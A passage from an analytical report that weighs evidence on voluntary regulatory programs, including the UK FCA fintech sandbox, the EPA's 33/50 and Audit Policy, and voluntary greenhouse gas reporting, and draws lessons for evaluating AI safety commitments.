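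Even the evidence for screening is modest. Sandbox firms had about twice as many employees as the firms they were paired with and larger liabilities, but not more assets. The design also can't show whether stronger firms were more likely to apply or whether the FCA chose the stronger applicants.

The clearest positive result is that when a firm entered the sandbox, more high-growth start-ups appeared outside it in the same industry two and three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that competitors can copy a regulatory solution once one firm has agreed it with the FCA. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform persuaded the FCA to let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment.

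Imitation may be only part of the explanation. A founder who set up a company two quarters after a rival entered the sandbox did so at about the time the rival's test ended, which is fast for an imitator. Firms may also apply to the sandbox when their field is about to grow quickly, in which case new competitors would have arrived anyway. The economists also tested several time gaps for each outcome, so a few significant results are less surprising than they would be from a single test.

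### How the two studies can disagree

The choice of outsiders can't fully explain the disagreement, because Hellmann and colleagues still found no gain when they compared earlier sandbox entrants with later ones. Several other differences also matter.

| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the main funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Main comparison | Firms that entered later | One similar high-growth start-up per firm |
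| Follow-up after entry | Until mid-2019 | Up to three years |
| Share of quarters in which firms raised capital | 6.1% | 15.1% |
| Change in that share after entry | Up 3.1 points | Down 1.4 points, not significant |

Whether a study finds a gain could depend on how long it follows firms. Suppose (with invented numbers) that without a sandbox, 90 firms would each raise one round of funding within three years, 30 of them in each year. The sandbox reassures investors, so 45 firms now raise their round in the first year, 25 in the second and 20 in the third. A study would find a 50% increase after one year but no change after three. Cornelli and colleagues had only about two months of data after the last cohort entered, and the gains they found faded after about two years. The Hellmann study had an average of more than ten quarters of data on sandbox firms after entry.

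The models also differ. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. The main estimate in such a model can describe one type of firm instead of the average firm, depending on how the variables are coded. Hellmann and colleagues controlled for such characteristics without letting the effect vary, and they suggest that this partly explains the different results.

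Small samples are another reason for caution. The Hellmann figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 percentage points after entry to a rise of about 6. The 3.1-point increase in the Cornelli study is well within that range, but a 50% increase on a starting rate of 19.6% would be nearly 10 points, which is outside it. The studies therefore conflict if the sandbox multiplies a firm's chances by 1.5, but not if it adds a few points.

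Both studies share a weakness that more data of the same kind would not fix. The FCA admits firms when they are ready to test, which is also when a start-up has something to show investors. For example, one firm might finish its product and enter in June 2017, while another is still writing code and enters a year later. If investors fund the first firm that summer, the funding will look like an effect of the sandbox, though the finished product may have been the reason. Similar funding before entry can't rule this out, because until then neither firm had a product to show. The smaller gains for firms whose chief executives have legal training are some evidence against this, since readiness alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

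If the sandbox also helps competitors, the comparison firms benefit too, and both studies will understate its effect. If investors instead move money from those competitors to sandbox firms, the studies will overstate how much new funding the sandbox creates. Both possibilities are hard to rule out with a few dozen firms.

The FCA probably admitted firms that were stronger than average, and the sandbox may have helped some of them raise money sooner. It is much less clear that they raised more in the long run. A better test would compare admitted firms with applicants that narrowly missed a place, or allocate some places by lottery among qualified applicants. Neither study does this, although the FCA knows who applied.

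### A misleading comparison of failure rates

By April 2021, 22% of the fintechs that had taken part in the sandbox had gone out of business, according to a count by the news site AltFi cited in *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* (Chatenay, 2021). Chatenay compared this with a claim that 60% of new British businesses fail within three years. His point was that any start-up struggles to survive, but a reader could easily conclude that the sandbox had cut the risk of failure by almost two-thirds.

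That conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because the FCA had picked the entrants. For the fourth cohort it accepted 29 of 69 applicants, five of them large firms, according to Finextra's *FCA welcomes firms working on crypto-assets to latest sandbox cohort*. The 60% figure, for which Chatenay cites a business incubator's blog, covers new businesses of every kind, including those that would never have had a product ready to test. It also measures survival from when a business opens, whereas many sandbox firms had already survived a year or more of the risky period before they entered.

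The firms had also been under observation for different lengths of time. The fourth cohort had entered less than three years earlier, and the fifth less than two, so neither had a three-year failure rate yet. Because the second cohort had had a year longer to fail than the fourth, their closure rates of 38% (nine of 24 firms) and 17% (five of 29) are not directly comparable.

However, follow-up time explains only a little of the gap with ordinary businesses. If firms closed at a steady rate and 60% had closed after three years, about 58% of the fourth cohort would have closed by April 2021. The rest of the gap must come from the kind of firm the FCA admitted, the sandbox itself or errors in the figures, and the comparison can't separate these. Even the number of participants is uncertain. AltFi counted 108 entries over six cohorts, while Cornelli and colleagues counted 118 accepted firms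 in the first five.

The FCA's own success figures have a similar problem. Its 2019 evaluation, *The Impact and Effectiveness*, reported that about 80% of firms that had successfully tested were still operating. That figure excludes firms that dropped out or whose tests failed, which are the most likely to have closed. The FCA had earlier announced that around 90% of firms completing tests in the first cohort were moving towards a wider launch. Only 75% of accepted firms had completed testing, so this was about two-thirds of those admitted.

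### Rule changes and consumer harm

Funding, survival and patents matter to firms and investors. Regulators also want to know whether they have learned enough to improve their rules and whether customers were better off, but there is far less statistical evidence on either question.

The main evidence on whether sandboxes change rules comes from the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), which covers 73 sandboxes in 57 countries. About half of the regulators surveyed reported that live testing had led to a change in regulation. In Malaysia, the central bank let four firms test remote identity checks on customers and then drafted rules for them. Kenya's markets regulator used a test of a crowdfunding platform to write guidelines for that kind of lending.

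These are regulators' reports on their own programs, and some of the rules would probably have changed anyway. In interviews, several policymakers credited the changes to open discussion with firms, which doesn't require a sandbox. In one survey, advice offices, where a firm can ask how the rules apply to it, had helped 2,163 firms, while sandboxes had helped 180. Singapore's regulator gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and in three-quarters of the applications it received, the firm withdrew or went ahead without needing the sandbox.

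There is even less evidence on consumers. The World Bank reported that no jurisdiction had recorded a consumer complaint against a sandbox firm. The safeguards may have worked, but most tests involved few customers, and customers may not know that a product is being tested or where to complain. The World Bank recommended surveying customers after tests.

In one test during the sandbox's first year, a bank's customers used an app that suggested when they could afford to move money into savings. The FCA reported that they saved significantly more than a comparison group of similar customers. This result is more direct evidence of consumer benefit than any funding figure, but it comes from one short test of one product, and the FCA did not report how much more they saved. The FCA also said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the sandbox's effect on competition.

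Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviewed ten years of evidence and found that studies had concentrated on the success of participating firms. No study in her review compares complaints, customer losses or later enforcement between firms in sandboxes and similar firms outside them. Cornelli and colleagues said it was too early to assess effects on consumer welfare or financial stability.

The closest thing to a study of harm is Doug Sarro's legal research on Canadian sandboxes for crypto trading platforms, which Allen discusses. Sarro found that regulators often failed to anticipate new risks. They tended to act when a risk resembled a familiar one from traditional securities markets, or after serious harm to consumers had attracted public attention. They also kept supervising platforms under sandbox arrangements long after the firms had supposedly left. His findings show that a regulator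 can watch firms closely for years and still miss important risks, but they can't show how often sandboxes harm consumers.

The two UK studies end before the FCA's AI testing programs began, and neither measures what the regulator learned. The second gap matters for AI because governments run AI pilots largely to learn about risks.

### Admission as an endorsement

If investors react to admission before a test has produced results, the regulator is influencing the market it is trying to observe. Critics object that admission works as an official endorsement and privileges the chosen firms over their competitors. Participants told Deloitte (2018) that they gained credibility, which fits this view. A rejected competitor has to find its own legal advice and may have to explain the rejection to investors.

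Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, add that customers and investors may find it hard to tell a reliable product from one that government support is propping up. Allen argues that when an agency has chosen a firm and feels responsible for its success, it can become the firm's cheerleader and may then be reluctant to share what it learns with other regulators. According to the World Bank, Germany's financial supervisors decided against a sandbox partly because they feared that admitting firms would create conflicts of interest.

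The usual response is to make entry easier and its rules clearer. Knight and Mitchell recommend admitting as many qualified firms as possible, publishing detailed findings, and stating that regulators will not treat a firm with suspicion for staying out. The World Bank judges that transparent applications and clear entry criteria reduce the endorsement problem "somewhat, although not entirely". Regulators still can't stop investors from holding a firm's absence against it.

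Australia took this approach further than Britain. Under the scheme the World Bank describes, an eligible firm could notify the regulator and start at once. It could operate for up to 12 months without a full licence, with fewer than 100 retail customers and total exposure of up to A$5 million. Because the regulator did not select firms, taking part was little evidence of a firm's quality. An open scheme should therefore be less of an endorsement, and it may do less to help firms raise money if the British gains came mostly from that endorsement. It also gives the regulator a broader mix of firms to learn from, with less supervision of each.

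By contrast, the FCA's acceptance rate has fallen, to 10% in 2025/26, according to its *Theme 4*. It most often turned firms down because they did not need its support or because their product was not new enough. The FCA attributes the lower rate to higher demand and to some firms using other forms of help, and it supported about as many firms as in the previous year. Even so, a place may impress investors more now than in the first year, when a third of applicants got one.

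Admitting every applicant would not make a sandbox's participants representative, because firms would still decide whether to apply. As Allen points out, a regulator learns nothing from a sandbox about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law and so need no relief from it. The regulator also learns nothing about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them, and those may be the firms it most needs to understand.

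## Comparisons of joiners and non-joiners in environmental programs

Firms that stay out of a voluntary program are usually the hardest to study. In American pollution programs, however, researchers can compare them with joiners because a separate law requires plants to report their pollution whether or not they join. Under the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which dates from 1986, manufacturing plants tell the EPA each year how much of each listed chemical they release or send elsewhere for treatment, and the EPA publishes the figures.

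Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009) note in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* that plants do not have to report to the inventory if they have fewer than ten full-time employees, or if they make less than 25,000 pounds of a chemical and use less than 10,000 pounds. Plants also change how they estimate their releases, which can look like a change in pollution. These problems probably affect joiners and non-joiners about equally.

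### Why a 47% fall proves little

The EPA's 33/50 program is the best-studied case. According to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), the EPA invited about 8,000 companies, and the roughly 1,300 that joined accounted for over 60% of the 1988 releases of the 17 target chemicals. Releases fell by 47% between 1991 and 1995, and by the EPA's count the country reached the 50% target a year early.

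However, the target measured reductions from 1988, three years before the EPA first invited companies to join. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, calculate that releases had already dropped by 29.5% by 1991, so industry had nearly met the 1992 goal of 33% by the program's first year. The EPA estimated that more of the fall came after 1991. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, was also forcing manufacturers to phase out two of the 17 chemicals. Those two made up about 14% of the 1988 total and fell by 86% during the program, while the other 15 fell by 40%, so the two accounted for about a quarter of the total fall. Manufacturers also knew that stricter air standards were coming for the target chemicals, and the publication of TRI data from 1989 had embarrassed some of the largest polluters.

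Companies that did not join faced the same pressures and also cut their releases. Vidovic and Khanna report how much releases fell from 1991 to 1995 for several groups.

| Group | Fall among joiners | Fall among non-joiners |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's records (1,287 joined, 6,143 did not) | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly traded companies in their sample (197 joined, 171 did not) | 42.4% | 43.6% |
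| All plants of joining companies (1,060 joined, 5,751 did not) | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Plants of the 197 publicly traded joiners (126 joined, 1,908 did not) | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Depending on the group, joiners did 13 percentage points better than non-joiners or about one point worse. Even the largest gap doesn't measure the program's effect, because joiners might have cut more than non-joiners anyway.

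### Different answers from the same records

Most economists who evaluated 33/50 tried to solve this problem in two steps. They first estimated each company's or plant's chance of joining from facts such as its size, industry and past pollution. They then checked whether those with a higher predicted chance cut their releases more. The prediction leaves out a company's private plans, which could affect both its decision to join and its pollution. The method works only if at least one factor used in the prediction affects pollution solely through joining. Economists usually chose the date the EPA invited each company to join. The EPA invited 600 companies in March 1991 and the others later.

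In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) applied this approach to chemical companies and concluded that the program had reduced releases. When Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, the result for the chemical industry reversed. In a 2007 company-level study, the two economists who wrote the 2011 paper found that the benefit disappeared once they allowed for cuts made before 1991 and the general downward trend. Innes and Sam (2008) also allowed for trends but still found a significant reduction.

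These economists had no records of which plants had joined. A company counted as a joiner if it sent the EPA a letter. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, used plant-level records and found that joining plants cut their releases significantly faster. In their data, the joining companies owned about 5,800 plants, of which only 1,033 made a commitment of their own. In their 2008 draft, the yearly rate of reduction was 35% higher at joining plants, but only about 6% higher if every plant of a joining company counted as a joiner. About 18% of the plants had joined, and 18% of 35% is roughly 6%, so the two figures are consistent with the other plants in those companies doing nothing extra.

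The 35% figure looks too large. In the draft's calculation, a joining plant that released 109,000 pounds in 1990 would have released 19,000 pounds in 1995, a fall of more than 80%, but the total releases of joining plants fell by only about half.

Vidovic and Khanna also used plant-level records but reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 2,034 plants, all belonging to the 197 publicly traded joiners, and compared the 126 plants that had joined with the rest. In two of their three main models, joining had no statistically significant effect. The third, which accounts for government inspections, shows a significant reduction, although they write in their conclusion that none does.

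| Study | Who counts as a joiner | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies that joined | Other chemical companies | Joining reduced releases |
| Gamper-Rabindran (2006) | Every plant of a joining company | Plants of other companies | Varies by industry; no benefit in chemicals |
| Bi and Khanna | Plants that joined | All other eligible plants | Joining plants cut faster |
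| Vidovic and Khanna | Plants that joined | Other plants of the same joining companies | Mostly no significant effect |

The studies may disagree because a company could keep its promise by cutting releases at any of its plants, including those in Vidovic and Khanna's comparison group. That would make joining look less useful than it was. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Vidovic and Khanna also found no significant effect in a wider sample of 8,583 plants, which included plants of companies that had stayed out. When they used Bi and Khanna's method on that sample, joining plants seemed to have increased their releases, though the evidence was weak.

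The two teams also disagree about a technical assumption. Vidovic and Khanna assume in their main models that a plant's cuts between 1988 and 1990 affected its later releases only through its likelihood of joining and the level its releases had already reached. Bi and Khanna tested a similar assumption on their own data and rejected it. Vidovic and Khanna's tests found no problem, but they had only 126 joining plants.

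Vidovic and Khanna found no significant effect of 33/50, but with so few joiners, this is a weak finding. The estimate from the first of their three models implies that joining lowered a plant's releases by about 43%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 75% reduction to a 29% increase. Their results therefore don't rule out a large benefit.

### Large polluters in one program, cleaner plants in another

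Companies that joined the 33/50 program polluted more on average than those that didn't, although sceptics expect volunteers to be the firms with least to hide. According to Vidovic and Khanna's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2011), a supplement to their paper, the average joiner released 2.13 million pounds of the target chemicals in 1990, and the average non-joiner 0.29 million. Most of this gap arose because joiners were larger companies. Per million dollars of sales, joiners released about 810 pounds and non-joiners 650, a small difference compared with the variation among companies.

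The EPA was partly responsible, because it approached the largest polluters first. In this sample, 66% of joiners were in the first group invited, compared with 13% of non-joiners. Inspectors had also visited joiners' plants almost four times as often as non-joiners' plants. Companies may have seen joining as a way to improve relations with inspectors. The program promised only publicity and technical information, but an early version of Innes and Sam's study found that inspections of joiners declined in 1993–95.

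Joiners had also been cutting their releases faster before the program existed. From 1988 to 1990, their average releases fell by about 24%, compared with about 12% for non-joiners. If both trends had continued, joiners would have kept cutting releases faster than non-joiners after 1991 even without the EPA's program.

Brouhle and colleagues studied the Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary pledge for metal-finishing plants. In 1996, members released an average of 4,595 pounds of listed chemicals into the air, compared with 7,964 pounds for non-members. This gap came entirely from the most polluting fifth of each group, about 40 plants in all. In the next fifth down, members released more than non-members. After the researchers controlled for other characteristics, a plant's emissions did not help predict whether it would join. Membership in the industry's trade association was a much better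 predictor, as 80% of the program's members belonged to the association, compared with 35% of non-members.

A regulator therefore can't assume that volunteers are the best or the worst firms in an industry. Who joins depends heavily on whom the organisers invite and through which channels. The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026 resemble 33/50 in this respect, because the government approached the largest AI companies. The signatories include several companies with the most capable models, but that is little evidence of how careful they are.

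### A pledge with a rule in the background

The EPA and several trade groups launched the Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers at the end of 1997. Members promised to meet seven goals by 2002, including cutting releases of organic chemicals by 90% and metals released to air and water by 50% from 1992 levels. In return they received free environmental audits, technical advice and interns to help with paperwork. The industry also faced a real threat of regulation, because the EPA had proposed limits on wastewater from metal products plants in 1995 and proposed a stricter version in 2001. The EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule in 2003, after an analysis showed that half of the industry's job shops would close.

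Brouhle and colleagues followed 199 plants, 65 of them members. Before adjustment for differences between plants, members' average air emissions fell by 7% between 1995 and 2003, while non-members' fell by 56%. The members' figure depends heavily on the starting year, rising to 30% if the comparison starts in 1996. The raw comparison also doesn't account for cleaner plants having fewer cheap cuts left to make. When the researchers adjusted for starting emissions and other differences, plants that were more likely to join cut their emissions more, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

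They found a much stronger relationship with the threatened rule. Plants that reduced the share of their emissions that the rule would cover also made larger cuts overall, whether or not they were members. This fits the idea that the threat drove the cuts, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated both from the same emissions data. Suppose a plant emits 100 pounds, of which the rule would cover 60, and it cuts the covered part by 40 pounds. Its total falls to 60 pounds and the covered share falls from 60% to 33%. Both figures would fall whatever the plant's reason for cutting. The sample also contains no metal finishers in an industry that didn't face the threat, so it can't show how they would have behaved without it.

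Whether the program looks like a success or a failure depends on the years studied. Up to 1999–2000, likely members cut their total air emissions less than other plants did. After that, as the EPA prepared and then proposed its stricter version, they cut them more. Members may have wanted to convince the EPA that their pledge made the rule unnecessary.

### An industry code and a club for good performers

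American chemical companies created Responsible Care after the Bhopal gas disaster damaged the industry's reputation. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other firms from 1991 to 1996. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih 2007) summarises their results: the industry's chemical releases were falling, but members reduced theirs more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past, membership made no significant difference. This suggests that members' slower progress had more to do with the kind of firm that joined than with the program itself.

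A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also found no reduction in pollution from membership, according to Hoang, McGuire and Prakash's *Is there Life after Death?* (2016). The trade association introduced outside audits in 2005, nine years after King and Lenox's data end, so their result is weak evidence about a code whose members know they will be audited.

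The EPA's Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009, aimed to recruit only good performers. It offered them public recognition and some regulatory relief, including a lower priority for routine inspections. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash compared members with similar plants that had not joined and found that members stood out more for their eagerness to engage with government and local communities than for their environmental performance.

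That finding complicates comparisons of joiners with non-joiners, because no pollution database records how outgoing a plant's managers are. The same trait could matter among AI developers. A company with a large policy team may join many voluntary AI safety pilots simply because it employs people whose job is to talk to governments.

### Small effects in the climate programs

Under the Climate Challenge program, electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the US Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gases. Eric Welch and colleagues (2000) studied the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997. Joining had no apparent effect on carbon dioxide emissions, and the utilities that their model predicted would make the largest pledges reduced their emissions less than others did.

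Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) followed the same program up to 2000 and found no significant difference overall between participants and non-participants. But utilities that joined at the start were more likely than late joiners to take real action rather than cooperate only symbolically. Bi and Khanna's draft shows a similar pattern for 33/50. Plants that joined in 1991 made large reductions, while later joiners did not differ significantly from non-joiners. Late joiners may have wanted a label that earlier members had already made respectable. But early joiners also had more time to act, and in 33/50 they included the large polluters that the EPA had invited first, so neither result proves that early joiners did more because they were more enthusiastic.

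Morgenstern and colleagues evaluated two other programs using unusually good data, confidential Census records on manufacturing plants. Climate Wise, an EPA program that began in 1993, asked companies to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, pledge specific actions and report on progress. The Department of Energy's registry, known as 1605(b), simply accepted reports of reductions and let companies choose their own baseline. The economists linked the Census records to 377 of 671 Climate Wise participants, which owned 2,311 plants, and 83 of 383 registry participants, which owned 1,791.

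Their preferred method was matching. They estimated each plant's chance of joining in a given year from its size, sales growth, energy spending, industry and region. They then paired each joiner with the non-joiner whose chance was closest and compared how the two plants' energy spending changed over the next one to three years. For example, if a joiner's electricity bill rose by 2% and its partner's by 6%, the pair would suggest a saving of about 4%.

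Across all pairs, the effects on fuel and electricity spending were below 10% and probably below 5%. Neither program had a clear effect on fuel. Registry participants spent 4% to 8% less on electricity for at least three years, while Climate Wise participants spent 3% to 5% more at first, but this increase disappeared after two years. Morgenstern and colleagues doubted that Climate Wise had raised electricity use, because growing plants were more likely to join and matching on the value of sales might not fully correct for this.

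Energy bills are also an imperfect measure of emissions. Some of the larger reductions that Climate Wise participants reported were in nitrous oxide from chemical plants, which would not show up in a fuel bill. Switching from coal to gas could also lower emissions without lowering costs. The programs may therefore have cut emissions more than the bills suggest, although an effect as large as the agencies claimed seems unlikely.

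### What matching and selection models cannot remove

Two plants can look identical in every database and still have different plans. Suppose both have 200 employees, make the same parts and release the same amount of solvent. One has already ordered equipment that will halve its releases next year. It joins the program because it can promise a reduction it was going to make anyway, while the other plant stays out. A researcher who matches them will credit the program with the whole reduction.

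Hidden plans of this kind could account for the entire gap between joiners and non-joiners in the 33/50 data. In a hypothetical case where joining had no effect, companies with cuts already planned might have reduced their releases by 60% and the others by 20%. If the companies with plans produced 54.5% of joiners' releases but only 26% of non-joiners' releases, total releases would have fallen by 41.8% among joiners and 30.4% among non-joiners, as in the EPA's records. Data on past trends would reveal some of these plans, but not recent ones.

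Selection models are meant to correct for hidden differences between joiners and non-joiners, but they need factors that influence only the decision to join, and these are rare. Morgenstern and colleagues tried a plant's distance from the nearest EPA regional office and local membership of an environmental group, but neither predicted joining well. The resulting estimates for Climate Wise ranged from a 76% fall in electricity spending for plants that joined in one year to an 82% rise for those that joined in another. Morgenstern and colleagues set these estimates aside.

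The invitation to join 33/50 predicts participation much better, but it may be closely connected with how much a company pollutes. Hoang and colleagues argue that the EPA chose the first 600 companies for their place in *Fortune* magazine's rankings, not their emissions. Vidovic and Khanna say those companies had the highest releases of the target chemicals. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, the method can mistake a difference between large and small polluters for an effect of joining.

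When Hoang and colleagues compared changes at joining and non-joining plants directly, 33/50 appeared to have reduced toxicity-weighted releases by 25% during its life. When they based the estimate on which companies were invited to join, it rose to 66%. The same method implied that joining had cut releases of chemicals outside the program by 94% in 2005–2013, at least a decade after 33/50 ended. Hoang and colleagues see this as a lasting change in how companies handled pollution, but it seems more likely that the first 600 companies invited differed from the rest in ways that had little to do with the program.

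The EPA offered its advice on preventing pollution to every company, so non-joiners may also have benefited from 33/50, much as a sandbox may help competitors outside it. Better matching of joiners to non-joiners would not correct for this.

As with sandbox places, a lottery would have removed much of this uncertainty. The EPA sent its 33/50 invitations in five waves between 1991 and 1994, and it could have drawn lots among similar companies to decide which were invited first. Researchers would still have needed many companies. More than 6,000 companies stayed out of 33/50, but the White House accord of 2026 has six signatories and only a handful of comparable developers outside it. With so few firms, an evaluator has little hope of estimating an average effect and has to check what each company did.

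## Voluntary reports checked against independent records

An evaluator can check what a single company did if someone else has recorded the same activity. This is possible for the power companies that reported to the Department of Energy's greenhouse gas registry, the same program in which Morgenstern and colleagues found modest electricity savings among manufacturers. A power plant's carbon dioxide emissions depend mainly on the fuel it burns, and federal agencies collect data on power plants whether or not their owners submit voluntary reports.

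### A registry that accepted partial reports

Congress created the registry in section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. Under the U.S. Code (1992), companies certified the accuracy of their own reports and could use them "to demonstrate achieved reductions of greenhouse gases". They could report reductions from closing a plant or obeying an existing rule, as well as from voluntary efforts.

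The Department of Energy made its first guidelines, in 1994, flexible to attract as many participants as possible. Its *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) explains that firms could choose which gases to report, and whether to report their total emissions, their reductions, or just one project that lowered part of their emissions. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 organisations had taken part.

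Suppose a power company emits 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. It refits one plant, saving 200,000 tons, and expands another, adding 900,000, so its total rises to 10.7 million. It could report only the refit to the registry, and its entry would truthfully show a reduction of 200,000 tons. A rival that cut its total by 300,000 tons but didn't join would not appear. Anyone who relied on the registry would wrongly rank the first company above its rival.

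For example, figures from the NRDC, an environmental group, show that by 1999 a hundred power companies had reported emissions reductions from more than 450 projects, while the industry's carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 20.3% since 1990. This doesn't show that any report was false, since emissions might have risen even more without the projects. The emissions figure also covers the whole industry, so the companies that reported reductions may not be the ones whose emissions grew.

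Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that registry participants reported with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions, but their emissions rose while non-participants' emissions fell. Participants might have been selling more electricity, but joining also had no significant effect on the change in a firm's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output). Readers of the registry therefore had little reason to think that participants were becoming cleaner than other firms.

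Participants tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure, which had the most to gain from a record of voluntary action. Pressure from environmental groups made firms less likely to join, and Kim and Lyon suggest these groups saw the program as greenwash. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, pressure from critics similarly leads some firms to report nothing rather than report selectively.

A record of total emissions can expose selective reporting, but it can't show whether an individual project saved as much as the company reported. In the invented example, the total of 10.7 million tons would show that the company's emissions had grown, but checking the 200,000-ton saving would require an estimate of what the old equipment would have emitted.

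The department tightened the rules in 2006 by separating "reporting" from "registering". To register its reductions, a large emitter had to supply emissions data for the whole organisation and show an overall reduction. Other firms could still file partial reports, and independent verification remained optional. Some commenters wanted every participant to receive the same recognition, but the department replied that this would give large emitters less reason to do the more expensive work.

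The records were still hard to use under the better rules. *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?* (Matisoff, 2011) notes that researchers had to extract the data from a series of reports and appendices that the government had not updated online since 2005. In 2025 the department proposed rescinding the requirements for reporting, certification and independent verification. Lewis (2025) supported the proposal on behalf of a free-market advocacy group in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*.

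### Scores based on companies' own answers

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that sends companies a questionnaire about their emissions and climate plans. Stanny (2013), in *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms*, found that many S&P 500 companies answered the questionnaire between 2006 and 2008 without disclosing how much they emitted or how they calculated it.

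CDP also scores companies, which gives them a reason to shape their answers. Callery and Perkins (2017) used several statistical methods in *Unmasking Strategic Disclosure* and found that firms tended to give misleading accounts of their performance to raise their scores, without making substantive improvements. They returned to the subject in *Detecting False Accounts in Intermediated Voluntary Disclosure* (2020), where "intermediated" means that an organisation such as CDP stands between the company and its audience. An investor who sees only the score may trust it because CDP issued it, even though the company supplied the answers. The evidence is a pattern across many firms, so it can't prove that any particular firm meant to mislead.

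Some CDP participants were sincere, however. Matisoff compared power plants whose owners took part with similar plants whose owners didn't, and found that participation was associated with lower carbon intensity but not lower total emissions. His data came from the plants, so the result didn't depend on what their owners had told CDP.

A company that reports its total can still mislead by changing what the total covers. E&E News' *'Unrig the data.' How utilities embellish carbon cuts* describes how American Electric Power sold the Gavin coal plant but left its emissions in the company's totals for earlier years. This made the sale look like a reduction, although EPA data showed that only six American power plants emitted more than Gavin between 2017 and 2019. Gipper, Sampson and Shi found a wider pattern in which firms that had bought or sold businesses applied accounting rules selectively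 to produce favorable trends.

They also found that firms underreported emissions for four years after a climate controversy. These firms hired outside assurers more often, but this reduced the underreporting only when the board also supervised the work. An assurer's signature is therefore weak evidence by itself. This matters for the 2026 White House accord, whose six signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors.

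Satellites can check a company's reported emissions without the company's help. In *Emissions dissonance*, Lepere, Maso and colleagues (2025) found that among companies that underreported, emissions observed from space were more than three times the reported amount. That ratio doesn't measure how common underreporting is, because it excludes companies whose reports matched or exceeded the satellite figures.

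### Firms that reported their own violations

Under its Audit Policy, which began in 1995, the EPA reduces or waives the penalty if a facility finds a violation through its own checks, voluntarily reports it within 21 days, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and those that repeat a recent one. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Some had only failed to file a report or label a hazardous material properly, while others had not installed legally required pollution controls.

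For a firm, reporting its own violations is riskier than signing a pledge because it may attract inspectors. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat these disclosures as a "red flag" (*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, 2008). A firm with much worse violations to hide should therefore be reluctant to report any, so a report might be a sign that the firm is policing itself properly.

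To test this, Toffel and Short matched 688 facilities that had reported their own violations with others in the same industry that had not. The matched facilities had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The researchers then counted accidental releases, such as those from ruptured tanks, at the facilities that had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory.

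After voluntarily reporting their own violations, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from a starting average of 1.7. The reduction was 23% at facilities with clean recent records. At facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, it was 7%, too small to distinguish from no change.

Toffel and Short concluded that self-reporting was a reliable signal only from firms with clean records. The evidence for that limit is weaker than for the overall fall. If self-reporting had been equally reliable in both groups, a gap this large would still have appeared by chance about 6% of the time. In the published version (2011), they concluded more generally that firms that reported their own violations improved their compliance and environmental performance.

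As in the pollution programs, matching can't rule out that these facilities would have improved anyway. But that matters much less to an inspector deciding where to go next, who only needs to know which facilities are likely to improve.

Inspectors seem to have used confessions in roughly this way. They visited facilities with clean records 23% less often after a confession, relative to similar facilities that hadn't confessed, but did not similarly reduce visits to those with recent violations. This makes the result on spills harder to interpret. Although the inventory was independent of the Audit Policy, facilities supply their own figures to it and may record accidents less carefully when inspectors come less often.

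Researchers could make this check because the EPA kept records on both groups and, in response to freedom of information requests, released the names of the facilities that had confessed. If the agency had promised those facilities anonymity, researchers could not have matched the confessions to later spills.

### An AI lender and its regulator

Upstart runs an online platform through which banks make consumer loans. Its machine-learning model predicts repayment from ordinary credit data and from facts such as an applicant's education and employment. In 2017, Upstart received the first no-action letter from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In the letter, the CFPB told Upstart that it didn't currently intend to act against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending.

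In return, Upstart agreed to give the CFPB information about its applicants, its lending decisions and its effect on people who have trouble getting credit. The CFPB said it was not endorsing any variable or modelling technique by issuing the letter.

Two years later, the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and that average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. Upstart's model approved applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often.

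Upstart had produced these results itself by running simulations on its own pool of applicants. The traditional model was a hypothetical version that used standard credit data and no machine learning. The bureau said in the same post that it had not replicated the analysis.

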